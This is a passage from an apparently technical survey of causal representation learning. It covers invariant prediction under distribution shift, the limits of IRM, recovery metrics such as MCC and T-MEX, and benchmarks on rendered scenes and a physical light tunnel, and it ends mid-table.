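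A less ambitious goal can also reduce the number of environments needed without changing its order of growth. In the setting of Ng and colleagues, one can learn only the *moral graph*, an undirected graph that links each variable to its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. For a chain of 100 variables, this takes 300 environments instead of 596, but each learned coordinate may mix a variable with some of its neighbours, including its effects.

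Intervening on a variable alone is not always enough to recover it. In the original two-sensor example, suppose we have only the observational data and environment B, where a hard intervention makes Z2 independent of Z1. A learner could replace Z1 with Z1 − 2Z2 and Z2 with 2Z1 + Z2. The first replacement has a variance of 5 in both environments, and the two replacements are independent in environment B, so the false variables fit the data as well as the true ones. Adding environment A, which changes Z1, removes the ambiguity. A user who cares only about the size of the herd may therefore need to experiment on the grass too.

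## From recovered variables to prediction under changed conditions

The theorems so far show that the latent variables, or something close to them, can be recovered. But even someone who knows all of these variables exactly still has to decide how to predict from them when conditions change, for example when classifying photographs from a new farm.

### A worked example

Suppose S is a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y is the severity of the resulting illness, and B is the level of a marker in the blood. In suitable units, with independent Gaussian noise:

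- S has mean 0 and variance 1
- Y := S + noise with variance 1
- B := aY + noise with variance 0.25

In the training hospital, a = 1. The best predictor of Y weights each source of information by its precision, the inverse of its noise variance. This is 1 for S and 4 for B, which gives

Ŷ = (S + 4B) / 5.

Its mean squared error is 0.2, while the best predictor from S alone, Ŷ = S, has an error of 1.

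Now suppose another hospital uses a different blood test, which changes a and nothing else. This is a sparse mechanism shift, since only one of the three mechanisms changes. The error of the trained predictor becomes

0.64(1 − a)² + (1 − 0.8a)² + 0.16.

| a | Error with S and B | Error with S alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 |
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 |

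The full predictor remains more accurate for any a between about 0.32 and 1.93. Using causes alone therefore protects against large shifts but reduces accuracy under small ones. In this example, it makes the error five times as large if nothing changes.

A third option is to use the causal model to update the predictor. Because Y is S plus independent noise, the covariance between S and B equals a in every hospital. The new hospital can therefore estimate a from patients without recorded severity, and then estimate the noise in the test from the variance of B. If a = −1, the updated predictor is (S − 4B) / 5, and its error is 0.2 again. This is the kind of partial relearning that Schölkopf and colleagues hoped for, but the user has to know that only the blood test changed. If the effect of exposure on severity had changed too, this calculation would give the wrong a.

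### What the worst-case guarantee requires

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use an example with the same structure to explain why a predictor can safely rely on causes. They allow any change to the equations for S and B. If a predictor gives B any weight, then for any limit on the error, some environment makes B large enough to exceed it. The same happens if the weight on S differs from 1, because S can also become arbitrarily large. Only Ŷ = S has a finite worst-case error.

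This guarantee has several conditions:

- The mechanism of Y must not change, except that its noise variance may vary up to some limit.
- No unrecorded variable may affect both Y and its causes. Otherwise, part of the relation between S and Y comes from that variable and disappears when someone intervenes on S.
- The learned relation between S and Y must also hold for the values of S that occur in the new environment.
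- Changes to the other variables must be potentially unlimited. If a can only vary between 0.5 and 1.5, the full predictor has a worst-case error of 0.68 and is the better choice even for a cautious user.

Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, calculate the worst case for limited shifts without assuming a causal model. They take two training environments and consider new ones that exaggerate the differences between them, by an amount that a number γ controls. For any linear predictor, the worst-case error equals its average error in the two training environments plus γ/2 times a penalty. The penalty is zero if the coefficients β satisfy

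(change in the predictors' second moments) × β = change in the predictors' products with Y.

Setting γ to zero gives ordinary regression, and increasing γ moves the coefficients towards a solution of this equation. That solution equals the causal coefficients if three further conditions hold. The average of Y given its causes must be the same linear function in every environment, the remaining error's relation to each predictor must be the same in every environment, and the two training environments must differ in all directions of the predictor space.

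In one simulation, a hidden variable affected both Y and its cause, and the second environment also shifted Y directly. The causal coefficients were 1 for the cause and 0 for an effect of Y. The robust coefficients were 0.44 and −0.92, so the most stable predictor relied mainly on the effect.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

The earlier farm example violates the most important condition, that the mechanism producing the target stays the same. Terrain determines where the cows are in that example, so a classifier that used only the causes of its target would rely on the grass. It would fail when the farmer moves the herd to the beach, because the move changes how the cows' location depends on terrain. The way a cow's presence affects the picture stays the same, but the classifier ignores the cow's appearance because it is an effect of the target.

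Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, use such effects to adapt a classifier without new labels. Suppose a cow detector fires on 80% of pictures with a cow and 10% of pictures without one, on any terrain and at any farm. At the seaside farm, it fires on 73% of the sand pictures. If p is the share of sand pictures that contain a cow, then

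0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.73,

so p = 0.9. The classifier can now treat sand as a sign of cows, even though nobody has labelled a single picture from this farm. The detector's two rates come from the training farms, and the 73% comes from unlabelled pictures. Goddard and Xiang call this *partial invariance*, because the relation between terrain and cows may change as long as the detector's behaviour doesn't.

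With L classes, the method needs L − 1 effects of the target whose mechanisms stay fixed and whose averages differ between the classes in sufficiently varied ways. A variant needs only one effect but assumes a particular formula for the class probabilities. The algorithm searches for suitable variables by checking whether the average prediction error for a candidate effect stays the same across training environments. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. A mechanism that was stable in training could also change later.

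In two-class simulations, the method averaged about 95% accuracy in new environments, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. These simulations favoured the method because they kept the effects' mechanisms fixed and changed the target's coefficients from positive in training to negative in testing. On a real optical system, the version with neural networks also beat all the baselines at classifying the brightness of a lamp's green light as low, medium or high.

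### Learning invariant predictors from raw inputs

Photographs don't come with a list of variables to choose from. Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) to learn a predictor that works across environments directly from the pixels. It requires data labeled by environment. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference shows that the link between cows and pasture is unstable. Shuffling the two collections together discards this information.

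IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ and a final layer w that turns Φ into a prediction. It looks for the pair with the lowest total error in the training environments, on the condition that the same w is the best final layer for Φ in each environment. For squared error, this means examples with the same value of Φ have the same average Y in every environment, provided that value occurs in each. In the hospital example, Φ = S meets the condition, but Φ = (S, B) does not because the best weights depend on a.

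This condition contains an optimization problem for every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They let Φ output the prediction itself, fix w at 1, and minimize

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ].

R_e is the error in environment e, and λ sets the weight on stability. If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is nonzero and the penalty applies. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that each choice of permitted representations and final layers defines its own class of "invariant" predictors, so this simplification can change which predictors count as invariant.

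The hospital example shows how the method can fail. Suppose there are two training hospitals, with a = 1 and a = 0.5, and consider

Φ = B − ½S.

In both hospitals, the best prediction of Y from Φ is Φ itself, so Φ satisfies both the original condition and the simplified one, although it depends mainly on the blood test. Its errors are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the same total as for S alone, so the IRM objective does not rank S above Φ. Φ is invariant across these two hospitals, but at a third with a = −1 its error is 10.5, worse than the 5.96 of the predictor trained only on the first hospital.

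Training data from a third hospital with yet another value of a would rule out this solution and every other linear solution that uses B. Another remedy is to require the same error variance in every environment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) assumes that the true invariant predictor meets this requirement. But Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately allow the noise in Y to vary between environments, in which case the requirement could also rule out the correct predictor.

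Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved much more general failures in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their linear model, if the training environments don't outnumber the unstable features, a predictor that relies on those features can satisfy the IRM condition and have a lower training error than the best truly invariant one. The failure is worse in the nonlinear case, where they constructed a representation that uses the stable features on almost all the training data, so its penalty is nearly zero, but switches to the unstable ones on data far from the training data. A predictor that uses this representation behaves like one from ordinary training in exactly the situations for which IRM was designed. The proof shows that the objective permits this solution, but not that training will find it.

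### What invariance is worth with finite data

Ordinary training on the pooled data often beats these methods on realistic benchmarks. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons. The training environments usually do not determine which features are stable, and the stable features may predict poorly in the environment the user cares about. They study whether a few labelled examples from that environment can help.

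Their main example has two causes of skin cancer and two symptoms. The target Y is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is Y plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, the averages of both causes and of one symptom's noise shift by t. A predictor trained on the old population then has the following error:

| Variables used | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
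| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The predictor that uses everything is best for shifts up to about 1.22. For larger shifts, the best predictor drops only the unstable symptom. Using causes alone is never best here, because the stable symptom adds information at no risk.

The training data may not be enough to identify which symptom is stable. Suppose the data come from two populations that differ only in the average of the first cause. Every set of variables that includes this cause then looks invariant. IRM returns the predictor that uses every variable, and its error grows without limit as t increases. *Invariant causal prediction*, an older method, keeps only the variables common to all the sets that look invariant. Here that leaves just the first cause, and the error again grows without limit because the second cause shifts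 in the new population.

Kostin and colleagues instead keep all the plausible sets and use labelled examples from the new population to choose among them. They fit one linear model per set on the old data and discard any that differ too much from a model trained only on the new examples. They then average the remaining models, discard those far from the average, and repeat.

The number of new examples needed depends on the gap Δ between the errors of the best candidate and the others in the new population. About 1/Δ times the logarithm of the number of candidates that survive the first step is enough, subject to a minimum that grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Kostin and colleagues proved that the dependence on 1/Δ is unavoidable. With fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably get within a small fraction of Δ of the error of the better of two candidates, even with unlimited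 old data. Larger shifts create larger gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot. If the gap is small, the examples can't identify the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one adds only Δ to the error.

When one candidate is nearly perfect and the gaps are large, the procedure can require considerably fewer new examples. A linear model with d variables, trained only on new data, needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε to get within ε of the lowest possible error. With good candidates, the required number no longer depends on ε. The procedure also guarantees an error at most a constant factor larger than that of training on the new examples alone. In simulations of the skin cancer case, four new examples were enough when the shift was large, but eight gave clearly better results when it was intermediate.

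Kostin and colleagues also tested the idea by predicting the brightness of the light source from images from the optical system. A frozen CLIP model turned each image into 512 numbers. The three training environments were a reference setting, one with a changed camera aperture, and one with a changed shutter speed. For each of the seven possible combinations of one or more environments, they trained three *linear probes*, which are linear models on top of fixed features. One used ordinary training, one used IRM, and one used groupDRO, a method that concentrates on the environment with the largest error.

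The three kinds of probe were nearly identical when trained on all three environments, and all had large errors in the new environment. Kostin and colleagues attribute this to too little variety among the environments and to features rich enough to fit all of them at once. The IRM probes used only one penalty strength, so this is weak evidence against IRM in general. When their own procedure was given labelled examples from the new environment, its error moved from that of the best of the 21 probes towards that of a probe trained on the new data. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples sometimes did worse than ignoring the old data. This experiment does not test causal representation learning directly, because nobody had separated the 512 features into causal variables.

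The size of the training set matters too. Berarducci and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes, then tested on 417 unseen interventions. Ordinary regression had lower error than their penalized method in 75.3% of the tests. With only 100 cells from each training environment, this share fell to 22.8%, although most differences were small. In the smaller experiment, cross-validation chose a weaker penalty, with γ at 0.28 instead of 1.93. The penalized method's gain may therefore come partly from the general benefit of regularization with scarce data, and not from closeness to the causal coefficients.

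### Outside the training range

So far, the user has had the correct values of the variables, but a learned encoder adds another source of error. Suppose a lamp's brightness always lay between 0 and 1 during training, and an encoder recovers it perfectly in that range. A second encoder could match it up to 1 and return 1 for every brighter image. Both fit the training data, so without further assumptions an identifiability theorem does not establish which one the user has. Even a predictor that uses only the right causal variable will fail at a brightness of 3 if the encoder outputs 1. Separately, the relation between brightness and the target may be unknown beyond 1.

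Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024) found conditions for predicting the effects of untested interventions in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*. They assume that an action A has a linear effect on the latent variables, and that the noise in these variables can take any value. For example, suppose a drug dose A varied between 0 and 1 during training, and

- Z := A + V, where V is standard Gaussian noise
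- Y := Z² + noise with mean 0

A user wants to know the average of Y at a dose of 3. A curve of Y against dose, fitted only to doses between 0 and 1, is little help. But the noise V sometimes raised Z to 3 or higher during training, so the user can learn that Y depends on Z². Because Z is linear in the dose, a dose of 3 gives Z a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so the average of Y is 3² + 1 = 10.

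The latent variable Z is observed only through images or measurements, but recovering it up to an affine transformation is enough for the later regression. Saengkyongam and colleagues do this by training an autoencoder whose average code must be a linear function of the action. In practice, the data support predictions only over a limited range of doses. At a dose of 1, Z exceeds 3 in about 2.3% of cases but practically never reaches 10, so the data could support a prediction for a dose of 3 but hardly one for a dose of 10.

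Yi and colleagues give a general criterion for when two models that agree on all the observed conditions must also agree on a new one. It again uses log-ratios of latent densities, here between each condition and a reference condition. Agreement extends to the new condition exactly when the change of variables that links the two models also matches their log-ratios there. Suppose, for instance, that the log-ratio is proportional to the dose, apart from a constant. Then doubling the dose doubles the log-ratio, and

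p(x | dose 2) ∝ p(x | dose 1)² / p(x | dose 0).

Any two models with this property that agree at doses 0 and 1 must agree at dose 2. If the drug's effect levels off after dose 1, both will make the same wrong prediction for dose 2.

The framework of Yi and colleagues requires every latent value to have positive density under every condition, much as Saengkyongam and colleagues require noise that can take any value. In both cases, the new condition changes how often latent values occur but does not introduce values that were impossible in training. This could cover a cow on a beach if cows sometimes stood on sand in the training pictures, but not a lamp three times brighter than any in the data. Covering the lamp requires an assumption about the form of the mixing function, such as the polynomial one of Ahuja and colleagues, since the values of a polynomial on a small region determine it everywhere.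 A camera sensor that saturates in bright light would violate this assumption, and the violation would be undetectable from images in the dimmer range.

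## Experiments on rendered and simulated scenes

Researchers can easily check whether an encoder has recovered a lamp's brightness if they know the true brightness, but photographs rarely come with that information. Face datasets, for example, list attributes such as age or hair colour but not the equations that connect them. Researchers therefore test most methods on computer-rendered scenes, where the programmer knows every variable, causal link and intervention.

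Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *CausalVerse* that a classifier built on a representation may adapt well to new conditions because of correlations that happen to help with the task. Researchers who judge a representation by its usefulness on real data can't tell whether this has happened unless they know the true variables.

### How to score recovery

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. The mean correlation coefficient was the most common score, used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two.

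To calculate the MCC, one pairs each of the n true variables Zi with a different learned coordinate Ẑπ(i), choosing the pairing π that gives the highest total:

MCC = (1/n) × max over π of Σ |corr(Zi, Ẑπ(i))|.

Suppose Z1 is the amount of grass and Z2 the size of the herd. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. An encoder returns

- Ẑ1 = Z1 + ½Z2
- Ẑ2 = ½Z1 + Z2

The covariance of Z1 and Ẑ1 is 1 + ½ρ, and the variance of Ẑ1 is 1.25 + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

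(1 + ½ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ),

and the correlation of Z2 and Ẑ2 is the same. If grass and herd are uncorrelated, this equals 0.89. The opposite pairing gives only 0.45, so the MCC is 0.89. This is a high score for an encoder with so much mixing. An encoder that returned the sum and the difference of the two variables would score 0.71.

*R²* is the share of a variable's variance that a regression on the learned coordinates explains:

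R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction error) / (variance of the true variable).

In the example, R² is 1 for both variables, because a regression on both coordinates can undo the mixing. A high R² with a low MCC therefore suggests that the representation contains the information but spreads it over several coordinates. R² from a nonlinear regression is a natural score for block-identifiability.

The *DCI* score has three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To measure disentanglement, a researcher trains a model to predict each true variable from the learned coordinates, and records how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. With two variables, a coordinate scores 1 if only one prediction relies on it, 0 if both rely on it equally, and 0.53 if the split is 90 to 10. The disentanglement score is a weighted average of these coordinate scores. Completeness measures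 whether each prediction relies on few coordinates, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

*Structural Hamming distance* is the number of arrows one has to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned causal graph into the true one. It can be zero even when the learned variables are wrong. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 linear models with three variables and very little noise, and mixed the second variable into the first coordinate. A standard algorithm still found the correct graph in 77 of them.

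### From single objects to kitchens

Von Kügelgen and colleagues introduced Causal3DIdent in their 2021 work on content and style. The dataset contains 277,000 images with ten latent variables that depend on one another by design. Each image shows a single unobstructed object against a uniform background, lit by one light source and viewed from a fixed camera position.

In *CausalWorld* (2020), a simulated robot arranges blocks into a target shape. Researchers can intervene on properties of the environment, most of which have two separate ranges of values, so they can train an agent on one range and test it on the other. The agent can receive the scene as images or as a list of numbers, and *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the numbers. An agent given the numbers doesn't need to find variables in pixels, so its success is little evidence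 about representation learning.

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023) used more cluttered scenes and tested robustness directly. Its simulated data consist of 100,000 pairs of images from 10,000 indoor environments. Each pair shows a scene before and after one of seven actions on one of 24 types of object, and a network has to name the action, such as opening or cleaning. Unlike in the pairs of Brehmer and colleagues, other things may also change between the two images. For example, the camera may move, or one object may hide another.

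Liu and colleagues trained networks on some combinations of action and object and tested them on others. In a second experiment, the test contained entirely new types of object. These are the accuracies for images with a single object:

| Training | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 36% | 94% | 48% |
| Penalty on object information | 95% | 41% | 94% | 50% |
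| Penalty on widespread changes | 96% | 47% | 94% | 54% |

The ordinary network had learned a shortcut. A classifier could predict the type of object from the network's internal code for the action with about 87% accuracy, even though opening a door and opening a box are the same action. The penalty in the second row discourages the network from keeping this information. The penalty in the third row applies the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The image code consists of blocks, and an action should change only the blocks that belong to it.

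Both penalties helped, but they relied on labels that are hard to get outside a simulator. The first requires someone to know that the object is the misleading feature and to label it. The second requires a record of which block each action affects. Even with these penalties, accuracy on new combinations was about half that on familiar ones. It also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 18 percentage points.

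In scenes with many objects, an ordinary network was 83% accurate on familiar types of object and 30% on new ones. When Liu and colleagues used the simulator's records to point the network to the object that had changed, these figures rose to 90% and 42%. A method that learned to divide scenes into objects without labels reached only 66% and 21%, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the method's encoder stayed fixed while the ordinary network could adapt to the task. On 2,632 pairs of real kitchen images, the best of five models was 52% accurate on familiar objects and 27% on new ones.

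### CausalVerse

CausalVerse, the largest of these testbeds in scope, has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, with 3 to 129 latent variables per scene. Four scenes show people in indoor settings, ten show physical processes such as falls and collisions, five show robots, and five show city traffic. The causal graphs follow the laws of physics in the physical and robot scenes, and social rules, such as stopping at a red light, in the traffic scenes. Chen and colleagues invented the graphs for the images of people and do not present them as realistic.

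Users can change the simulation to meet a theorem's assumptions. For example, they can set gravity in the falling scene to 4.9, 9.8 or 14.7 metres per second squared, which gives three environments that differ in one mechanism. They can also leave the data unchanged to test how a method performs when its assumptions fail.

Chen and colleagues did the latter on three image scenes, in which a ball rolls up a slope, a cylinder compresses a spring, and a ray of light bends as it enters ink. They compared four unsupervised methods with a supervised network that had access to the true values during training:

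| Method | MCC, slope | MCC, spring | MCC, light | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The supervised result shows that a network can extract the information from the images. Two of the unsupervised methods also kept most of the information, with an average R² above 0.9, but no method came close to separating the variables.

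The data did not meet the methods' assumptions. The sufficient-change method uses differences between domains and needs 2n + 1 domains for n changing variables, but the data had only four views. Mechanism sparsity requires sparse causal graphs, but nothing made these graphs sparse. As Chen and colleagues also point out, the multi-view method aims only to recover blocks of variables. They say the same of the contrastive method, but it comes from Buchholz and colleagues, who proved that individual variables can be recovered if there is a hard intervention on each.

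The scenes may also have lowered the MCC. In the spring scene, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass, and the mass and the spring's stiffness determine how far the spring compresses, so only three of the five variables can vary freely. Two of three are free in the light scene, and three of seven in the slope scene. An encoder that recovered every free variable perfectly and filled its other coordinates with noise would lose no information, yet its MCC would be about 0.43 for the slope, 0.60 for the spring and 0.67 for the light. The sufficient-change method scored 0.44, 0.61 and 0.68. This may be a coincidence, since an encoder that partly mixed the variables could have the same scores, but the low MCC does not prove that the method mixed them.

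Chen and colleagues then varied the domains in the images of people. With one indoor setting instead of four, the sufficient-change method did slightly worse, with an MCC of 0.32. Wrong domain labels did more harm, lowering R² to −6.8, which means that the prediction errors had almost eight times the variance of the variables themselves. The supervised network, which doesn't depend on domains, remained stable. Chen and colleagues also generated 40,040 new images of the spring with as many views as the theorem requires, and the method's MCC clearly improved. The theorem's condition therefore matters in practice, at least for this method and scene.

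Scores on video were lower still. Chen and colleagues tested five methods on videos of a falling object and of a robot arm handling objects. Li, Shen and colleagues' method for fast effects had the best MCC, 0.25 in both scenes, and the iVAE scored 0.19 in both. R² ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 and was lower for the falling object. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the small size of the objects in those videos.

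In 2026, Li and colleagues improved on TDRL's MCC of 0.24 on the robot scene, which has 57 variables that change over time. They kept TDRL's causal constraint but trained the encoder to give matching examples similar codes and other examples different ones. This raised the MCC to 0.36 and R² to 0.92, but most of the robot's variables were still poorly separated. When they kept the constraint but used a training task based on clusters of similar codes, the MCC was only 0.16. On images, the first task gave an MCC of 0.62 and the clustering task 0.48.

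### When the scores mislead

In the grass and herd example, the MCC depends on the correlation ρ between the two variables as well as on the encoder. The same mixed encoder scores 0.89 when ρ is 0, 0.94 when it is 0.5, and 0.99 when it is 0.9. The score rises because a mixture of two nearly identical variables is nearly identical to either one. Joshi and colleagues derived the formula for these scores and found MCCs of up to 0.97 for mixed encoders in simulations. The direction of the effect depends on the kind of mixing. For the encoder that returns the sum and the difference, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60.

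This is a serious problem for causal representation learning because variables that cause one another are usually correlated. Comparing methods on the same data is therefore more informative than looking at single scores. For example, Buchholz and colleagues reported a high MCC for ten causally related variables. Correlation alone is unlikely to explain that result, because an ordinary VAE scored much lower on the same data.

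Small samples can inflate the MCC too. With two samples, any two quantities that vary are perfectly correlated, and with a few more, chance correlations are still large. The MCC then picks the best pairing from all the candidates. Joshi and colleagues calculated it for pure noise. When the noise had as many coordinates as there were true variables, and there were two samples per coordinate, the MCC was 0.83. If there are many more coordinates than variables, their approximate lower bound for m coordinates and N samples is

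√(2 log m / N).

Joshi and colleagues warn against trusting the MCC when the number of coordinates is more than a tenth of the number of samples. But their formula for the MCC expected by chance grows very slowly with the number of coordinates, so for large representations the number of samples matters more than this ratio. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size in language models, the formula gives 0.58 for 50 samples and 0.18 for 500. They recommend scoring a random encoder of the same size alongside the trained one, which would be especially useful when the MCC is as low as it is on video.

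The MCC can also be too low. An encoder might sensibly represent an angle by its sine and cosine. Both are needed to determine the angle, but the MCC counts only the better of the two. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, encoders that used two coordinates per variable in this way scored about 0.85. When the encoders divided each variable's range among ten coordinates, the score fell to about 0.65, although no information was missing.

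The disentanglement part of DCI also drops to near zero for even moderate mixing, so it hardly distinguishes an encoder that a linear regression could repair from one that learned nothing. Adding coordinates can instead make the score too high. For linear mixtures, it rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per variable went from 1.5 to 10. The score does not account for missing variables either, because a variable that no coordinate predicts has almost no weight in the average. R² was the most reliable score in these tests, but it cannot distinguish a mixed encoder from one that separates the variables.

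### Learned variables as measurements

Yao and colleagues propose treating each learned coordinate as an instrument reading that should respond to only one causal variable. A good coordinate for herd size will still correlate with grass, because grass affects the herd. But among scenes with herds of the same size, it should not vary with the grass.

Their score, *T-MEX*, turns this into a statistical test. A *measurement model* specifies which causal variables each learned coordinate, or block of coordinates, should measure. For every coordinate Ẑj and variable Zi, one tests whether

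Ẑj is independent of Zi, given all the other true variables.

T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test result contradicts the measurement model, so lower is better. With enough data, the mixed encoder for grass and herd has a T-MEX of 2, because each coordinate also responds to the wrong variable. Its T-MEX is 2 even at a correlation of 0.9, where its MCC is 0.99. A perfect encoder would have an expected T-MEX of at most 0.1 if each test has a 5% false alarm rate and never misses a real dependence.

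The measurement model can come from an identifiability theorem or from the task. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of one recorded variable on another, and an unrecorded *confounder* affects both. The researcher can adjust for the confounder using any invertible transformation of it, and several confounders can remain mixed in one block. But if the treatment and outcome are themselves learned coordinates, the estimated effect depends on their units. If the learned treatment is twice the true treatment and the learned outcome is ten times the true outcome, the estimate is five times too large.

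Yao and colleagues tested T-MEX on such a problem with simulated data. The confounder was a latent variable, and two other latent variables were effects of the outcome. Using these effects for adjustment would bias the estimate. They compared three encoders:

| Encoder | T-MEX | R² for the confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 |
| Trained for only 51 steps | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Fully trained, with small amounts of the other two variables added | 2.00 | 0.94 |

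T-MEX closely tracked the bias in the estimated effect, but R² did not. The third encoder still has a high R² for the confounder, even though it now also contains information about the outcome. R² also makes the fully trained encoder look flawed, because it was at least 0.75 for the two variables that encoder should exclude. It was that high only because those variables are correlated with the confounder.

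They also applied T-MEX to classifiers that detect grooming in videos of ants from a randomized experiment. They tested whether each classifier's output still depended on the treatment once the ants' true behaviour was known. Among classifiers with more than 80% accuracy, those that passed gave significantly better estimates of the treatment's effect on average. Accuracy alone would not reveal this kind of error, because a classifier that makes few mistakes overall can still make them more often in one treatment group.

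T-MEX still requires the true variables for at least some of the data, so the reason for using simulations remains. Its results also depend on the choice of conditional independence test, and Yao and colleagues note that no valid test can detect every kind of dependence when the variables are continuous. T-MEX counts violations without measuring their size, so a trace of the wrong variable counts as much as a large amount if the sample is big enough to detect it.

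Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX fails when some variables determine others. In the spring scene, for example, the cylinder's height and radius determine its mass. Every coordinate is then independent of the mass given the other variables, even one that measures the mass perfectly, so T-MEX would count that coordinate as an error.

### What a simulator can establish

A good score on simulated scenes that satisfy a theorem's assumptions shows that training can succeed, but not that real photographs satisfy those assumptions. The same limit applies to the iVAE's artificial data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their handcrafted graphs may miss the complexity of real systems, and that their images lack natural noise, such as differences between camera sensors. An optical instrument whose settings are recorded can supply true variables without a renderer.

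Poor scores also need careful interpretation. The supervised network's results show that the images contain the necessary information, but the unsupervised methods may have failed because their assumptions were not met, training was unsuccessful, or the score was unsuitable. Changing one condition at a time, as in the spring scene with more views, can help separate these causes.

Neither experiment tests whether an encoder with a higher MCC would make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, such as a cow on a beach. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on new objects and combinations but not how well the networks had recovered the true variables. Chen and colleagues measured recovery but did not use the recovered variables to make predictions under changed conditions.

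## A test on a physical optical system

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices that produce real measurements under known settings. One is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two polarizing filters on rotating frames in between. Besides images, the light tunnel records 41 numerical variables, 32 of which the user can set. It runs experiments without supervision and can take tens of thousands of pictures a day.

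The physics of both devices is well understood, so Gamella and colleagues could draw up the devices' causal graphs and check them with randomized experiments. An arrow from X to Y means that an intervention on X changes the distribution of later measurements of Y. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because the effect may be too small to detect.

They also compared how well linear models predicted the reading of one light sensor from the light tunnel's other variables when conditions changed. The model that used only the causes of the reading, the three colour settings, was the most stable across interventions. Models with additional variables had smaller errors under the training conditions but larger ones when an intervention affected those variables. The hospital example shows the same trade-off, but here too the variables were supplied as numbers, so the test did not involve extracting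 them from images.

### From settings to pictures

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, by Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), uses the light tunnel to test methods that must find the variables themselves. The five latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light (R, G and B) and the angles of the two polarizers (θ1 and θ2). The observations are camera images and readings from light, current and angle sensors.

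The polarizers dim the light according to Malus' law. Of the light that leaves the first polarizer, an ideal second one transmits the share

cos²(θ1 − θ2).

This is all of the light if the polarizers are aligned, a quarter of it at a difference of 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees. In the simplest image model in *The Causal Chambers*, the picture is a hexagon of a single colour on a black background:

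image colour = cos²(θ1 − θ2) × (R, G, B) / 255.

This model turns five settings into three numbers, so it loses information. For example, the settings (200, 100, 50) with polarizers 45 degrees apart give the same picture as (100, 50, 25) with aligned polarizers. Turning both polarizers by the same angle also leaves the picture unchanged. If real images followed this model exactly, no method could recover the five settings from the images.

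Real images contain more information. Nearly crossed polarizers dim some colours more than others, and the polarizer frames reflect light into a ring around the centre of the image. Gamella, Bing and Runge trained a small network on 5,000 images labelled with the true settings. It predicted the settings for 500 new images with an R² of 0.976, so the settings can be recovered from the images, although the angles leave subtle traces.

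The images are also noisy. The light source switches on and off 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera in complex ways. The camera also adds noise. Buchholz and colleagues' theory could handle additive, independent noise, but the strength of the noise here depends on the polarizer angles. To find out how much such details matter, the researchers built a noiseless simulator of the tunnel. It calculates the sensor readings from physical formulas and produces the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real ones.

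### Three methods on the same apparatus

They tested one method from each of three families: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, and CITRIS. To rule out bugs, they first ran each method on synthetic data like the data in its original paper.

For the contrastive method, a computer drew the five settings from a linear structural causal model with Gaussian noise. It collected 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one setting.

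CITRIS received a sequence of 100,000 time steps. Red and the first polarizer drifted randomly, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polarizer turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer also set one randomly chosen variable to a random value and recorded which one.

| Method | Score | Real images | Simulated images |
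|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (higher is better) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |
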